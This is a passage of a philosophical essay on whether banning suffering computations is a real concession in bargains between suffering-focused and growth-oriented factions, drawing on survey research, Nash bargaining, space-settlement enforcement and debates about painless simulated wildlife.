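The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a suffering subroutine, unlike people who live beside a dirty river, cannot complain, move, or judge whether an offer of compensation is good enough. Its advocates must bargain for it using their own exchange rate, which may be too high or too low. Tomasik also assumes that the factions begin with a right to run painful programs. If the law gave negative utilitarians a veto instead, the factions would have to buy permission from them, though in Coase's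 ideal conditions much the same programs would run either way.

The Coase example also assumes that the factions would use painful algorithms unless the negative utilitarians gave them planets to stop. Even-handed factions would have switched anyway to a painless alternative worth 98, so the negative utilitarians would have given the planets away for nothing.

### How much happiness people ask for

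The size of the concession depends on how much good it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and psychologists have tried to measure this. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy, with feelings similar to falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with feelings similar to being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants considered the share of time that each person spent happy, and their average answer was 75 per cent.

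These participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To check, Caviola and colleagues ran another experiment with 278 people, using mild experiences. They told participants that the good experiences were exactly as intense as the bad, and that people in the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average requirement fell to 62 per cent for a population and 60 per cent for a life, or about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51, much as a classical utilitarian would.

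A further experiment, with 356 people, varied the intensity on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with mild states at −1 and +1.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy (+100) | Extremely unhappy (−100) | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy (+1) | Extremely unhappy (−100) | 82% | 4.5 |
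| Extremely happy (+100) | Mildly unhappy (−1) | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mildly happy (+1) | Mildly unhappy (−1) | 65% | 1.8 |

These answers make little sense as exchange rates between units of happiness and suffering. It takes 100 people at +1 to balance one person at −100, so an even-handed person would want more than 99 per cent of the population to be mildly happy. Participants asked for 82 per cent, so they gave extreme suffering much less weight than classical utilitarians do. When the happy people were in bliss and the others only slightly unhappy, about 1 per cent in bliss would have been enough, but participants asked for 62 per cent. They took intensity into account, but gave it far less weight than they would have by multiplying by it. Ratios of two or three to one reflect something about how cautious people are when they judge a population, but one shouldn't use them as *w* in the formula.

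The wording may also have pushed the answers up. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. One of them, Bruers (2025), suggested in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* also asking what percentages would make the world negative overall. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally but wants a clear margin for either verdict might require 60 per cent happy people to call the world good and 60 per cent unhappy people to call it bad. Reinstein, who summarised both evaluations, reports that the other, anonymous expert objected to describing an average of conflicting moral positions as what people believe. In one of the later experiments, fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness.

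Caviola and colleagues also found evidence pointing the other way. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people in a neutral state and to rate how much better or worse it would become with one extra person. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so the two judgements were about equally strong. MacAskill has cited this result as evidence that people's attitudes to creating happy and unhappy lives are symmetrical. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that the claim holds for that one question, but that Caviola and colleagues' paper found clear asymmetries elsewhere.

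Both findings are relevant to the ban. Running a painful program often creates a new mind, as in the question about the extra person. But the growth-oriented side would run it to get something in return, and people had to weigh one thing against another only in the questions about percentages.

People become much stricter when they have to inflict the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and somebody else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and the least anyone would accept was 800 minutes of pleasure. When the offer was one minute of pleasure for each of several people, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. The sample is too small to establish much, but launching a suffering computation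 is a lot like pressing that button, and a ban would not deprive someone who refused on principle of any benefit they had been willing to accept.

### A week of torture for forty years of bliss

Questions about one's own life avoid some of these complications. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a choice between dying painlessly now and undergoing a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. The bliss would last about 2,090 times as long as the torture, so someone who chooses death is judging that even this much bliss would not be worth the torture.

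Critics of suffering-focused ethics say they would accept months or even years of torture in exchange for about 40 years of happiness. Accepting four months, for instance, would imply that about 120 months of happiness can make up for one month of torture. The critics add that people who have survived long captivity and abuse often say they are glad to be alive, and that these survivors know far more about extreme suffering than philosophers do. This testimony is strong evidence that a life containing torture can be worth living for the person living it. It is weaker evidence that the exchange is worthwhile, because survivors are judging a whole life that contains relationships and plans as well as happiness, and their torture is already over.

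Whether people endorse such a trade also depends on when they are asked. Center on Long-Term Risk notes elsewhere that someone sitting at a computer might accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years. During the torture, almost anyone would want to cancel the deal, but after several years of bliss the same person might be pleased to have made it. Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that asking the person therefore cannot give an objective answer.

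Surveys of this kind of choice show wide disagreement. In November 2015 Tomasik paid about 100 people a dollar each to answer a few questions online, and reported the results in *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*. In one question, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful life to anyone who will first burn in petrol for one minute. Almost half of the respondents said they would refuse no matter how many years they were offered. Tomasik cautions that some people may not have trusted the genie or may have assumed that their burns would be permanent, and that the options, which ran up to a trillion trillion trillion years, may have encouraged extreme answers. *Survey Results* (2016), which covers a larger set of choices between suffering and death, found that the opinions of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex varied greatly and were inconsistent from one case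 to the next.

Tomasik's exchange rate depends on how bad the suffering is. In *Is my suffering focus a bias*, he writes that about 100 people feeling mild pleasure might outweigh one person in mild pain. He thinks it would take billions of years of happiness to outweigh a minute of burning alive, if any amount would be enough. The formula's single *w* is therefore a simplification, and it would be more realistic if *w* rose with the intensity of the suffering. Tomasik would then want a ban in a wide range of cases if the program were in pain, and in practically every case if it were in agony.

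A ban on agonising programs may be a smaller concession than it appears. If nearly half of ordinary people would refuse a minute of burning whatever they were offered in return, many growth-oriented people probably share their horror. They too would then demand more of other goods in exchange for suffering, and would be reluctant to run agonising programs even without a ban. The concession is largest for an unusually consistent classical utilitarian.

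Choices within one life also may not tell us how to treat separate minds. Center on Long-Term Risk describes someone on a hot beach who crosses burning sand for the pleasure of a swim, which seems a sensible trade. A hypothetical supercomputer could use 10 per cent of its power to create moments of walking on hot sand and 90 per cent to create moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less clear that one should run both, because nobody who feels the sand gets to swim. The operator could also easily avoid the pain by leaving out the sand and using the spare power for more swimming.

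### The very repugnant conclusion

Anyone who lets happiness make up for suffering at a fixed rate must accept both the "repugnant conclusion" and the "very repugnant conclusion". The first, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of wonderful ones. The second is that the larger population is better even if it also includes many lives of horrible suffering, provided it has enough lives that are barely worth living.

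Suppose that in one possible world, ten billion people live in bliss, each with a wellbeing of 100, for a total of one trillion. In a second world, ten billion people live in agony at −100 each, and 300 trillion more have slightly good lives at 0.01 each. The slightly good lives add three trillion and the agony subtracts one trillion, so the total is two trillion. A classical utilitarian must prefer the second world. If these were the only two options, a ban on suffering would require choosing the first, which they would count as a loss of one trillion units of wellbeing.

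Giving suffering extra weight only raises the number of slightly good lives needed to outweigh it. At an exchange rate of 10, the agony subtracts ten trillion and the paradise is better. But with 1,200 trillion slightly good lives instead of 300 trillion, the second world's total is two trillion again. Some lexical views avoid the conclusion, as do views on which happiness has value only because it relieves suffering, but these views have awkward implications too. If only total suffering matters, for example, creating many lives of agony can be an improvement if it spares each member of a vast population a slight discomfort.

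The very repugnant conclusion doesn't prove that growth-oriented values make the ban a sacrifice, because nothing in the example connects the agony with the barely good lives. A utilitarian who could create the 300 trillion slightly good lives without the ten billion terrible ones would do so, and would gain another trillion units. The painless alternative is then just as productive, so the ban gives up nothing. It requires a sacrifice only if something ties the agony to the good lives, as the child's misery is tied to the happiness of Omelas. Designers of digital worlds might find such ties much less often than philosophers do.

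### Whether expansion favours people who tolerate suffering

Even if most growth-oriented people have scruples about suffering, the people who do most of the expanding might not. Some writers on space settlement argue that competition will select against concern for suffering. If two groups that value pleasure race to settle the galaxy, and one regards suffering as bad while the other regards nothing as bad, only the first has to spend time and resources making sure its expansion doesn't cause too much misery. If these writers are right, the largest civilisations, whether human or alien, will tend to care little about suffering.

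The earlier example shows how this could happen. The scrupulous group willingly gives up 2 units out of every 100 by choosing the painless alternative, which is worth 98. A group that is indifferent to suffering keeps all 100. If both groups reinvest everything they produce, and growth depends only on output, the indifferent group will be about twice as large as the other after 35 rounds. Suffering-focused negotiators might then face a party for which every restriction is a real loss, so the ban would be a concession and would be hard to get.

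Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, gives a reason to expect a weaker effect. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so a tiny advantage in speed would gain the Locusts little. A probe slower by one part in a trillion would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of ten billion light-years. In an infinite universe with resources everywhere, the same advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take nearly everything. The Eudaimonians can also limit any delay by sending their probes first and building their happy societies later.

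Defenders of the selection argument reply that creating happiness is easier to postpone than preventing suffering. If painful subroutines help to design the probes or run the first settlements, a group that objects to them has to do without them from the start. It must also take precautions against wars with other civilisations before it meets them.

This reply has some force, but a slower learning program is less of a handicap than a slower spaceship, because engineers do most of their learning before launch or after arrival. If painless methods delayed a launch by a decade, the probes would still travel at the same speed, and their reach would shrink by ten light-years out of billions. The handicap would be serious only if painless programs were much worse, or if rivals were close enough for a short delay to be decisive. Selection also needs a long period of open competition. If one coalition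 settled the rules before expansion began, its members' existing values would matter more than the values that competition would have favoured.

### What animal farming shows

Animal farming provides more direct evidence, because people already accept suffering there for the sake of something else. Few people think it good that farm animals suffer, and shoppers would presumably choose the same meat at the same price without the suffering, but they buy the meat anyway. One contributor to the discussion *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* lists harms that chickens have suffered through indifference, including confinement, disease, and accidental boiling alive during slaughter. Breeding chickens for productivity also caused chronic pain and other health problems. The contributor suspects that optimising for productivity usually harms the individual animals, and worries that the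 same could happen to digital minds that can suffer.

In the formula, *b* is the value of the meat, *b′* the value of the best meal without it, and *s* the suffering of the animal. The two meals differ mostly in taste, price and habit. Someone who gave a chicken's pain similar weight to their own would probably conclude that the extra pleasure was not worth it. People who keep buying chicken must therefore give its pain little weight, avoid thinking about it, or fail to do what they believe is right.

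How much of a concession the ban is depends on which of these explanations is right. If people give little weight to the suffering of minds unlike their own, a ban on painful digital labour would make them lose almost everything they gain from the pain, so it would be a concession even where the painless alternative was nearly as good. If people merely avoid thinking about the matter, a ban would change what they do, but they would lose little by their own standards. The promise would be valuable, but Victoria's worry about Paul would apply in a new form, because he would be giving up meat that he already thought he shouldn't eat.

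The comparison is limited in other ways. Farmers and breeders have to work with animals that evolved to feel pain, whereas software engineers choose their designs more freely and might be able to remove the pain while keeping the productivity. Shoppers can also tell themselves that chickens feel very little, which would be harder to do with computations if people could recognise suffering in them. People who have thought hard about filling the universe with flourishing also differ from typical shoppers.

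The digital case is also more worrying because people can see a chicken's distress but might see a suffering subroutine only as a processing cost. Tomasik warns that "profit and power may take precedence over pity". Competing companies would face the same pressure as farmers, who may lose customers to their neighbours if they pay to give their hens more room.

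## What the ban is worth in a bargain when both sides want it

Companies under this kind of pressure might all prefer a world without painful programs and run them anyway, because any company that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. A law against such programs would benefit them, so they would not need anything in return for accepting it. The third answer is therefore that suffering reducers should give little in return for a ban that the other side also wants, though both sides may still have good reasons to make it binding.

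### How a bargain divides the gains

Tomasik describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, suffering included, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. If they fight, the winner controls everything. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. In one version the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Neither side will accept a deal worth less to it than fighting.

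Both sides can do better by making a deal than by fighting, because they value the animals differently. The welfarists could remove insects that the ecologists hardly value and leave the large mammals alone. Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get *x* points, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *x*²/100. When *x* is 20, the ecologists get 96. When *x* is about 44.7, they get 80, which is what they expect from fighting. Every division between those two points leaves both sides better off than a fight would.

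The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such divisions, which is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over the default. This avoids having to compare the ecologists' points with the welfarists'. If one side doubled its scale, every product would double and the same division would still have the highest. Here the product is

(*x* − 20)(20 − *x*²/100).

The product of the two sides' gains peaks where 3*x*² − 40*x* − 2,000 = 0, which gives the welfarists about 33.3 points and the ecologists 88.9. (Tomasik tries values of *x* two points apart, so his table shows the best division near 34 and 88.) Compared with fighting, the welfarists gain 13.3 points and the ecologists gain 8.9.

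Now suppose that a ban on suffering computations would be worth another 30 points to the welfarists and would take no points from the ecologists. If the ecologists would impose the ban anyway, it comes into force whoever wins, and under any deal. Fighting is then worth 50 points to the welfarists, and every possible deal is worth 30 more to them than before. Nash's solution gives the welfarists 63.3 points and the ecologists 88.9. Because the ban adds 30 points to the welfarists' score with or without a deal, the gains from the deal are still 13.3 and 8.9, and the ecologists get nothing in return for the ban.

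The ecologists would get something for the ban if they wouldn't bother with one unless asked. Without a deal, the welfarists could then get a ban only by winning, so fighting would be worth 26 points to them. Nash's solution now gives the ecologists about 94 points and the welfarists 54.5, of which 30 come from the ban and 24.5 from wildlife. The welfarists have given up almost nine points' worth of wildlife policy for a ban that the ecologists lose nothing by accepting. A promise can therefore earn something in return without being a concession, as long as the promised thing wouldn't have happened otherwise.

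### The right price for a promise

The arithmetic is simpler if one side can transfer value to the other without losing any. Suppose the growth-oriented side controls the computers, and the suffering-focused side has something useful to offer, such as votes or a claim to some distant stars. The suffering-focused side gains 30 from the ban and the growth-oriented side loses 4, perhaps because the best painless programs are slightly less efficient. Together they gain 26. To split this equally, the suffering-focused side transfers 17, which leaves it with 30 − 17 = 13 and the growth-oriented side with 17 − 4 = 13.

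If the growth-oriented side would have refrained from running suffering computations anyway, its promise to refrain changes nothing, and the other side should give nothing in return. Often nobody will be sure whether it would have refrained. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that engineers will find a painless program good enough for the growth-oriented side to adopt without being asked. The promise then has only a 10 per cent chance of mattering, so its expected benefit to the other side and its expected loss to the growth-oriented side are both a tenth of what they would be if it were certain to matter.

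| Chance of refraining without a deal | Expected value to the buyers | Expected cost to the sellers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 4 | 17 |
| 50% | 15 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These payments assume that the sellers are as uncertain as the buyers. If the sellers already know what they will do, only those who were going to refrain anyway will accept an offer of 1.7. Those who were going to run the computations would lose 4 by stopping, so they will refuse. The buyers could raise their offer to 4, but they think the promise is worth only 3. With these numbers, no offer high enough to stop the computations is worth making once the buyers put the chance of refraining above about 87 per cent.

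Ord notes that people often can't tell what they would have done without a deal. This usually hinders trade, but here it would help, because a group that really doesn't know what it would have done could accept 1.7 and still give the buyers something in return.

People concerned about suffering also need something to offer in exchange for the ban. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power, so a small movement can't expect much. He advises against settling too early because, if concern for suffering is likely to spread, its advocates may get better terms later. The founders of a promising company might refuse to sell it for the same reason. But waiting is risky too. Groupon, for example, turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google and was worth less than that by 2012.

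### Enforcement and insurance

Even if suffering reducers should give up almost nothing in exchange for the ban, they still have a reason to negotiate for it, because shared values don't restrain people who don't share them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers "destroyers", rare people who would ruin the future for everyone else if they had the power. It estimates, in what it calls a wild guess, that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million of those who hold power are destroyers. If one founder in a million wanted to torment digital minds, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a million independent settlements had such a founder.

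In that model, a destroyer reduces the value of the whole future to zero. A cruel founder would control only one settlement, though that would still matter a great deal to suffering-focused people. Forethought suggests that other powerful people could demand verifiable commitments from a destroyer before letting them leave the solar system. They could require the same of anybody who wanted to found a settlement. Similarly, Bostrom notes that widespread moral disapproval of simulating human history would not prevent it unless a civilisation also stopped the few individuals who wanted to do it.

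Enforcement gets much harder once the settlers have left. Tomasik imagines a parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. News of a violation at the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the reply would take another 55 million. A settlement breaking the rules could also destroy inspectors. One remedy is to put members of every faction in each galaxy so that they can watch one another. A simpler one is to agree on the terms before the first probes leave, while everyone is still close enough to check compliance.

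Agreeing early would also protect against changes in values. Tomasik doubts that digital minds would keep their original goals after billions of years of learning, and galaxies out of contact could develop different moral views. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), on deals made before or during a rapid AI take-off, argues that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as people can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

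The paper gives the example of two great powers with equal chances of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. If each power cares equally about every tenfold increase, this gamble is as good as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each power 5,000. Both should therefore want a deal beforehand, but whichever won would have no reason to offer one afterwards.

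The growth-oriented side could protect its own scruples in much the same way. Suppose its present members would never run suffering computations but fear that their successors might. A binding ban would then leave those successors worse off by 4, but the present members would not regard this as a loss worth compensating, because they too would want to stop their successors. They might help pay for enforcement. Suffering-focused people would make good inspectors, since they would be the least tempted to overlook a violation.

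A ban drafted before people understood digital suffering well might also outlaw harmless programs and permit ones that involve suffering. Forethought recognises that rash agreements could do great harm, and suggests more modest deals, for example with expiry dates. But a ban with an expiry date would not insure against changing values, because successors who no longer cared about suffering could wait for it to lapse. It would be better to make the aim permanent and let later generations revise the list of forbidden programs as they learn more, although successors acting in bad faith could abuse that power.

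### A cure for free-riding

Agreement can also help when everybody has the right values and keeps them. In a thought experiment from Forethought's paper on moral public goods, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. They value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same quantity of the shared good, and care very little about simulations of other people. Without an agreement, they all choose simulations of themselves. If they all switched, each would lose one galaxy of self-simulations but gain a million galaxies of the shared good, which they would value a thousand times as much. Each would do better still if all the others switched and they didn't.

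The absence of suffering can be a shared good of this kind. Suppose that each of the thousand reluctant settlements described earlier gains 4 from running painful programs, after allowing for the suffering those programs cause, and loses 0.01 for every other settlement that does the same. A settlement that stops alone loses 4. But if all of them run painful programs, each gains 4 and loses almost 10 because of the others, so a ban covering all of them would leave each about 6 better off without any compensation.

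The settlements might still fail to pass the law. Forethought examined assurance contracts, in which people promise to contribute to a shared good only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires 90 per cent, each person can hope to be among the 10 per cent who benefit without contributing. In a model with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their private projects, the contract succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001 per cent as much, the chance of success is 0.001 per cent, even though each signatory would gain $900 worth of benefit for a $1 contribution if it succeeded.

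Better technology might not solve this. A person who expected such a contract could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and the organisers would then have no reason to include them. They would get what they used to want without paying for it. But everyone would have the same incentive, and if enough people acted on it, there would be no contract. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are currently the best way to pay for moral public goods.

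Unlike these contracts, a ban doesn't have to reach a threshold to do any good. If 900 of the 1,000 settlements stop, 90 per cent of the suffering stops. But the other 100 would keep their advantage and might outgrow the rest, so the ban needs an authority that can inspect and punish every settlement. Some people want to settle space to get away from such authorities. For them, admitting the inspectors could be a greater concession than giving up the painful programs.

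Retributivists could also use the same powerful government to create some of the suffering that the ban was meant to prevent. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as something people might coordinate to provide. If everyone had come to share exactly the same values and cared about nothing else, they would pursue their goals together without a deal. A ban is most useful to people who oppose suffering but also want things that compete with preventing it.

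### Whom to trade with

Suffering reducers may gain more by trading with people who don't care about suffering in computations. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if most people care little about digital beings, a minority who care could buy them much better treatment, provided the improvements are cheap. They expect advanced technology to help by making deals easier to arrange and enforce.

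They are less hopeful about trade between similar views, and describe a "narcissism of small differences". For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because a temple in a forest might please them both, whereas no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. The difficulty is greatest for people who always want more of what they value, however much they have. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* predicts that such values could become common once people are rich enough to satisfy all their other wants.

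Classical utilitarians and suffering reducers are somewhat like Annie and Bob, since both care about the experiences of digital minds. In an earlier example, a painful program yielded 100 units of benefit and 5 of suffering, while a painless one yielded 98 units of benefit. A classical utilitarian would switch to the painless program without being asked. A group indifferent to suffering would lose 2 units by switching, while suffering reducers who count each unit of suffering ten times would gain 48. To split the gains equally, the suffering reducers would have to give that group 25 units.

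The suffering reducers could try to bargain the price down towards 2 and ask the classical utilitarians to contribute, since the switch is also worth 3 to them. Even so, the indifferent group would earn money for doing what the conscientious group does for free, which would give anyone who noticed a reason to appear indifferent.

### Pretended cruelty and real threats

The blogger jefftk (2014), in *Counterfactual Trust*, imagines a homeowner with a sea view. A neighbour offers, for a fee, not to add a second storey that would block it. If the neighbour wants the extra storey but values it less than the homeowner values the view, both gain from the deal. But the neighbour may have thought of building only to collect the fee, and the homeowner has no good way to find out. jefftk suggests this difficulty is why people treat such offers as extortion.

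A group can have a large incentive to exaggerate how likely it is to run suffering computations. In the example with the ban, a group that would probably refrain can expect 1.7 for its promise, but it can expect 17 if it convinces the buyers that it would certainly run them. To convince them, it could publish plans for painful experiments or build the machines to run them. If the buyers still doubted it, the group might run a few suffering computations as proof, and the buyers' offer would then have caused some of the suffering it was supposed to prevent.

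Ord doubts that perverse incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed their offers made things worse would stop making them. This is reassuring if buyers can see the general effect of their offers and act together. But a buyer facing one group with a finished machine might still decide that paying is the best way to prevent the suffering in this case, even if regular payments encouraged other groups to build their own machines.

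Some of Ord's safeguards would help more than others. Both sides could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they broke the agreement. This would encourage the sellers to keep their promise, but it wouldn't show what they would have done if they hadn't made one. It is more useful to deal with people whose character is known and to have a long record of their past decisions. Buyers could also refuse to pay sellers to refrain from any activity that began after the payments became known.

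Funding research into painless algorithms, instead of paying for promises, also discourages pretence, because a company only pretending to need a painful algorithm would get software it had no use for.

An open threat works even if nobody believes the threatener enjoys cruelty. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

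If people did carry out such threats, the harm would be greatest on views that give suffering extra weight. Even if executed threats used only 1 per cent of resources, and the rest produced happiness as efficiently as the threats produced suffering, someone who gives a unit of suffering more than 99 times the weight of a unit of happiness would think the future worse than nothing.

Growth-oriented people hate suffering too, so they can be victims of such threats. An enforceable ban would protect them against blackmail, which gives them a selfish reason to support one as well as moral ones. But anyone who expected to profit from threats would have a reason to reject it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

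### What to ask for instead

Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests how suffering reducers might decide what to request. He discusses people in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, who can never communicate. Each helps the others on the assumption that those who reason similarly will do the same. People who can sign contracts don't need this speculative theory, but they face a similar choice about how to help one another.

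One option is to work on shared priorities, which are projects that several value systems support even if none ranks them first. Another is for each person to use their comparative advantage by doing what they are especially well placed to do for other people's values, even if their own values give them no reason to do it. Gloor thinks shared priorities are safer, because people who misjudge the cooperation have still worked on something they care about. Comparative advantage can produce larger gains, but someone who misjudges the cooperation may have worked for nothing, or even against their own values.

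Relying on shared priorities also disadvantages people whose priorities few others share. Gloor imagines two value systems: Straightforwardism, whose practical priorities most others share, and Complicatedism, whose priorities they mostly don't. If everyone picks popular projects, Straightforwardists get much of what they want and Complicatedists get little, though everyone believes they are cooperating. Gloor warns that Complicatedists who put all their effort into popular projects can't reasonably expect others to take more care on their behalf. A fair compromise would give extra weight to values that are unusually hard to benefit.

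A ban on useless suffering is a typical shared priority. Suffering reducers should support it, but if they accept it as their main reward for dropping their opposition to space settlement, they risk ending up like the Complicatedists. The other side could adopt a rule it already favoured and sincerely believe it had been generous.

They could instead ask for precautions that the growth-oriented side wouldn't take by itself. In the earlier example, an even-handed group would give up at most 5 units of benefit and suffering reducers would give up as many as 50, so precautions that required giving up 20 would be a real sacrifice for the group. These might include giving the benefit of the doubt to programs that have only a small chance of suffering, or funding much more research into painless algorithms than the group otherwise would.

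Suffering reducers could offer their comparative advantages in return. They have strong reasons to become experts at finding suffering subroutines, and other settlers who want to avoid causing suffering by accident might value that expertise. Suffering reducers could also give up claims to stars they don't need.

Tomasik notes that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but more willing when the other side also gives up something sacred. Settlers who feel a duty to carry Earth's forests and animals to other planets might be insulted by an offer of stars. They might listen more readily to people who had given up their own deeply felt opposition to settling space at all.

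## Worlds valued for being real

Settlers who feel a duty to carry forests and animals to other planets may not want those animals to be free of pain. They want real lions, and might regard a painless hunt as a show put on for visitors. Their objection is the realism requirement, the demand that a world contain the real thing, including its bad parts.

This reason for accepting pain differs from the earlier ones. A company with a painful learning algorithm only wants the learning, so research into painless programs could eventually give it everything it wants. Someone who holds the realism requirement strictly wants a world that includes the pain, so no such research could fully satisfy them. They needn't think that pain is good. They may pity every animal that suffers and still prefer that world to any version without the suffering, much as a reader can pity the characters in a tragedy without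 wishing for a happy ending.

### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

The ecologists were favoured in the contest between deep ecologists and animal welfarists described earlier, but in another version each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Tomasik supposes that whichever side first builds an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities or better, will control the reachable future. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to each side on the earlier scale of 0 to 100.

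The welfarists then propose to remove 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, again starting with those the ecologists care about least. They would keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity and add some painless substitutes. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory. Both sides would have 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. These numbers are illustrative. On the curve Tomasik uses for the uneven contest, Nash's solution would be slightly better for both sides, at about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists.

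The deal would fail with someone who thought a wilderness lost most of its value once anybody interfered with it. Tomasik mentions agents who value each additional share of resources more than the last, though he thinks they are rare. If the value of a wilderness grew with the square of the share left intact, saving 60 per cent of it would be worth only 36 points out of 100. Its defenders would rather fight than accept less than about 71 per cent.

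Tomasik suggests two kinds of painless substitute: lifelike robot animals that stop consciously suffering at appropriate moments, such as when a predator eats them, and simulations of Earth's original wildlife that skip the suffering computations in the animals' brains. Suppose the ecologists value a complete set of such copies at a fraction *r* of the originals. Replacing every animal would give them 100*r* points and the welfarists the full 100. In the even contest, the ecologists should accept if *r* is above 0.5. If they had an 80 per cent chance of winning, *r* would have to be above 0.8. Strict realists, for whom *r* is zero, would never accept.

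### Predators and "robot beasties"

One of Tomasik's two examples of people who might resist such substitutes is the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, whom he quotes as writing that respect for nature includes respect for "painful killings for the purpose of life support". Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, is more guarded than this quotation, which on its own sounds like approval of the pain. He calls the suffering and death of prey "important disvalues" that people must recognise, but argues that predation also has a tragic beauty that they can properly appreciate.

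Tragic beauty doesn't always require a real victim, since audiences find it in plays where no one is hurt. An admirer of wild predation could reply that a hunt isn't a performance, and that they would feel cheated to learn that the gazelle had felt nothing. Their complaint would then be partly about holding a false belief. Telling them beforehand that the gazelle feels no pain would remove the deception, though it might also spoil the pleasure.

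Other environmental philosophers are less attached to predation. Raterman, in *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, argues that a world in which no animal needed to prey on others would be better. Raterman concedes that people who lament predation oppose nature in some sense and fail to appreciate predators for exactly what they are, but thinks they can still be environmentalists. Everett, in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, denies that concern for animal welfare implies a low opinion of nature. Neither thinks that such concern commits people to protecting rabbits from foxes.

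Tomasik's other example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who he says would be less satisfied with robots than with real predators. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett writes that he loves knowing that bears and coyotes live in the woods on his farm in Maine, though he seldom sees them. He finds the idea of friends in artificial intelligence stocking the woods with "robot beasties" enchanting, but he would not feel "entirely compensated" for the loss of the animals. It matters to him that wild creatures, descended from wild creatures, live so close by. He is similarly delighted that Boston has concerts he never hears about. He attributes this to people caring whether their beliefs are true, including beliefs they will never check.

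Dennett's reasons are ancestry and wildness, and he doesn't mention the animals' pain. If gene editing left bears unable to feel agony, they would still be descended from wild bears, though he might think them less wild. Robots that felt agony would still have no wild ancestors, so making them suffer would not meet his objection.

A simulated bear would not live in Dennett's woods, whether or not it could suffer, so people who want biological wilderness have little use for simulated animals. A ban on suffering computations wouldn't affect forests of living creatures. These people would lose far more from Tomasik's other proposed safeguard, a promise not to spread wildlife to new planets. The ban is a sacrifice for a smaller group, who accept a simulated wilderness as real but insist that its animals suffer.

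### What a painless copy has to match

Someone who asks for a realistic savannah might want it to look right, want its animals to behave as real ones would, or want them to feel what real ones feel.

Making a simulated world look right is the easiest goal to achieve. Tomasik thinks future people might run simulations of nature for their beauty. The designers would need to draw only what visitors looked at. Most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, and the simulation could leave out almost all of those animals.

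A demand for the original feelings conflicts with the ban by definition, because anyone who insists that the gazelle feel terror is asking for a suffering computation.

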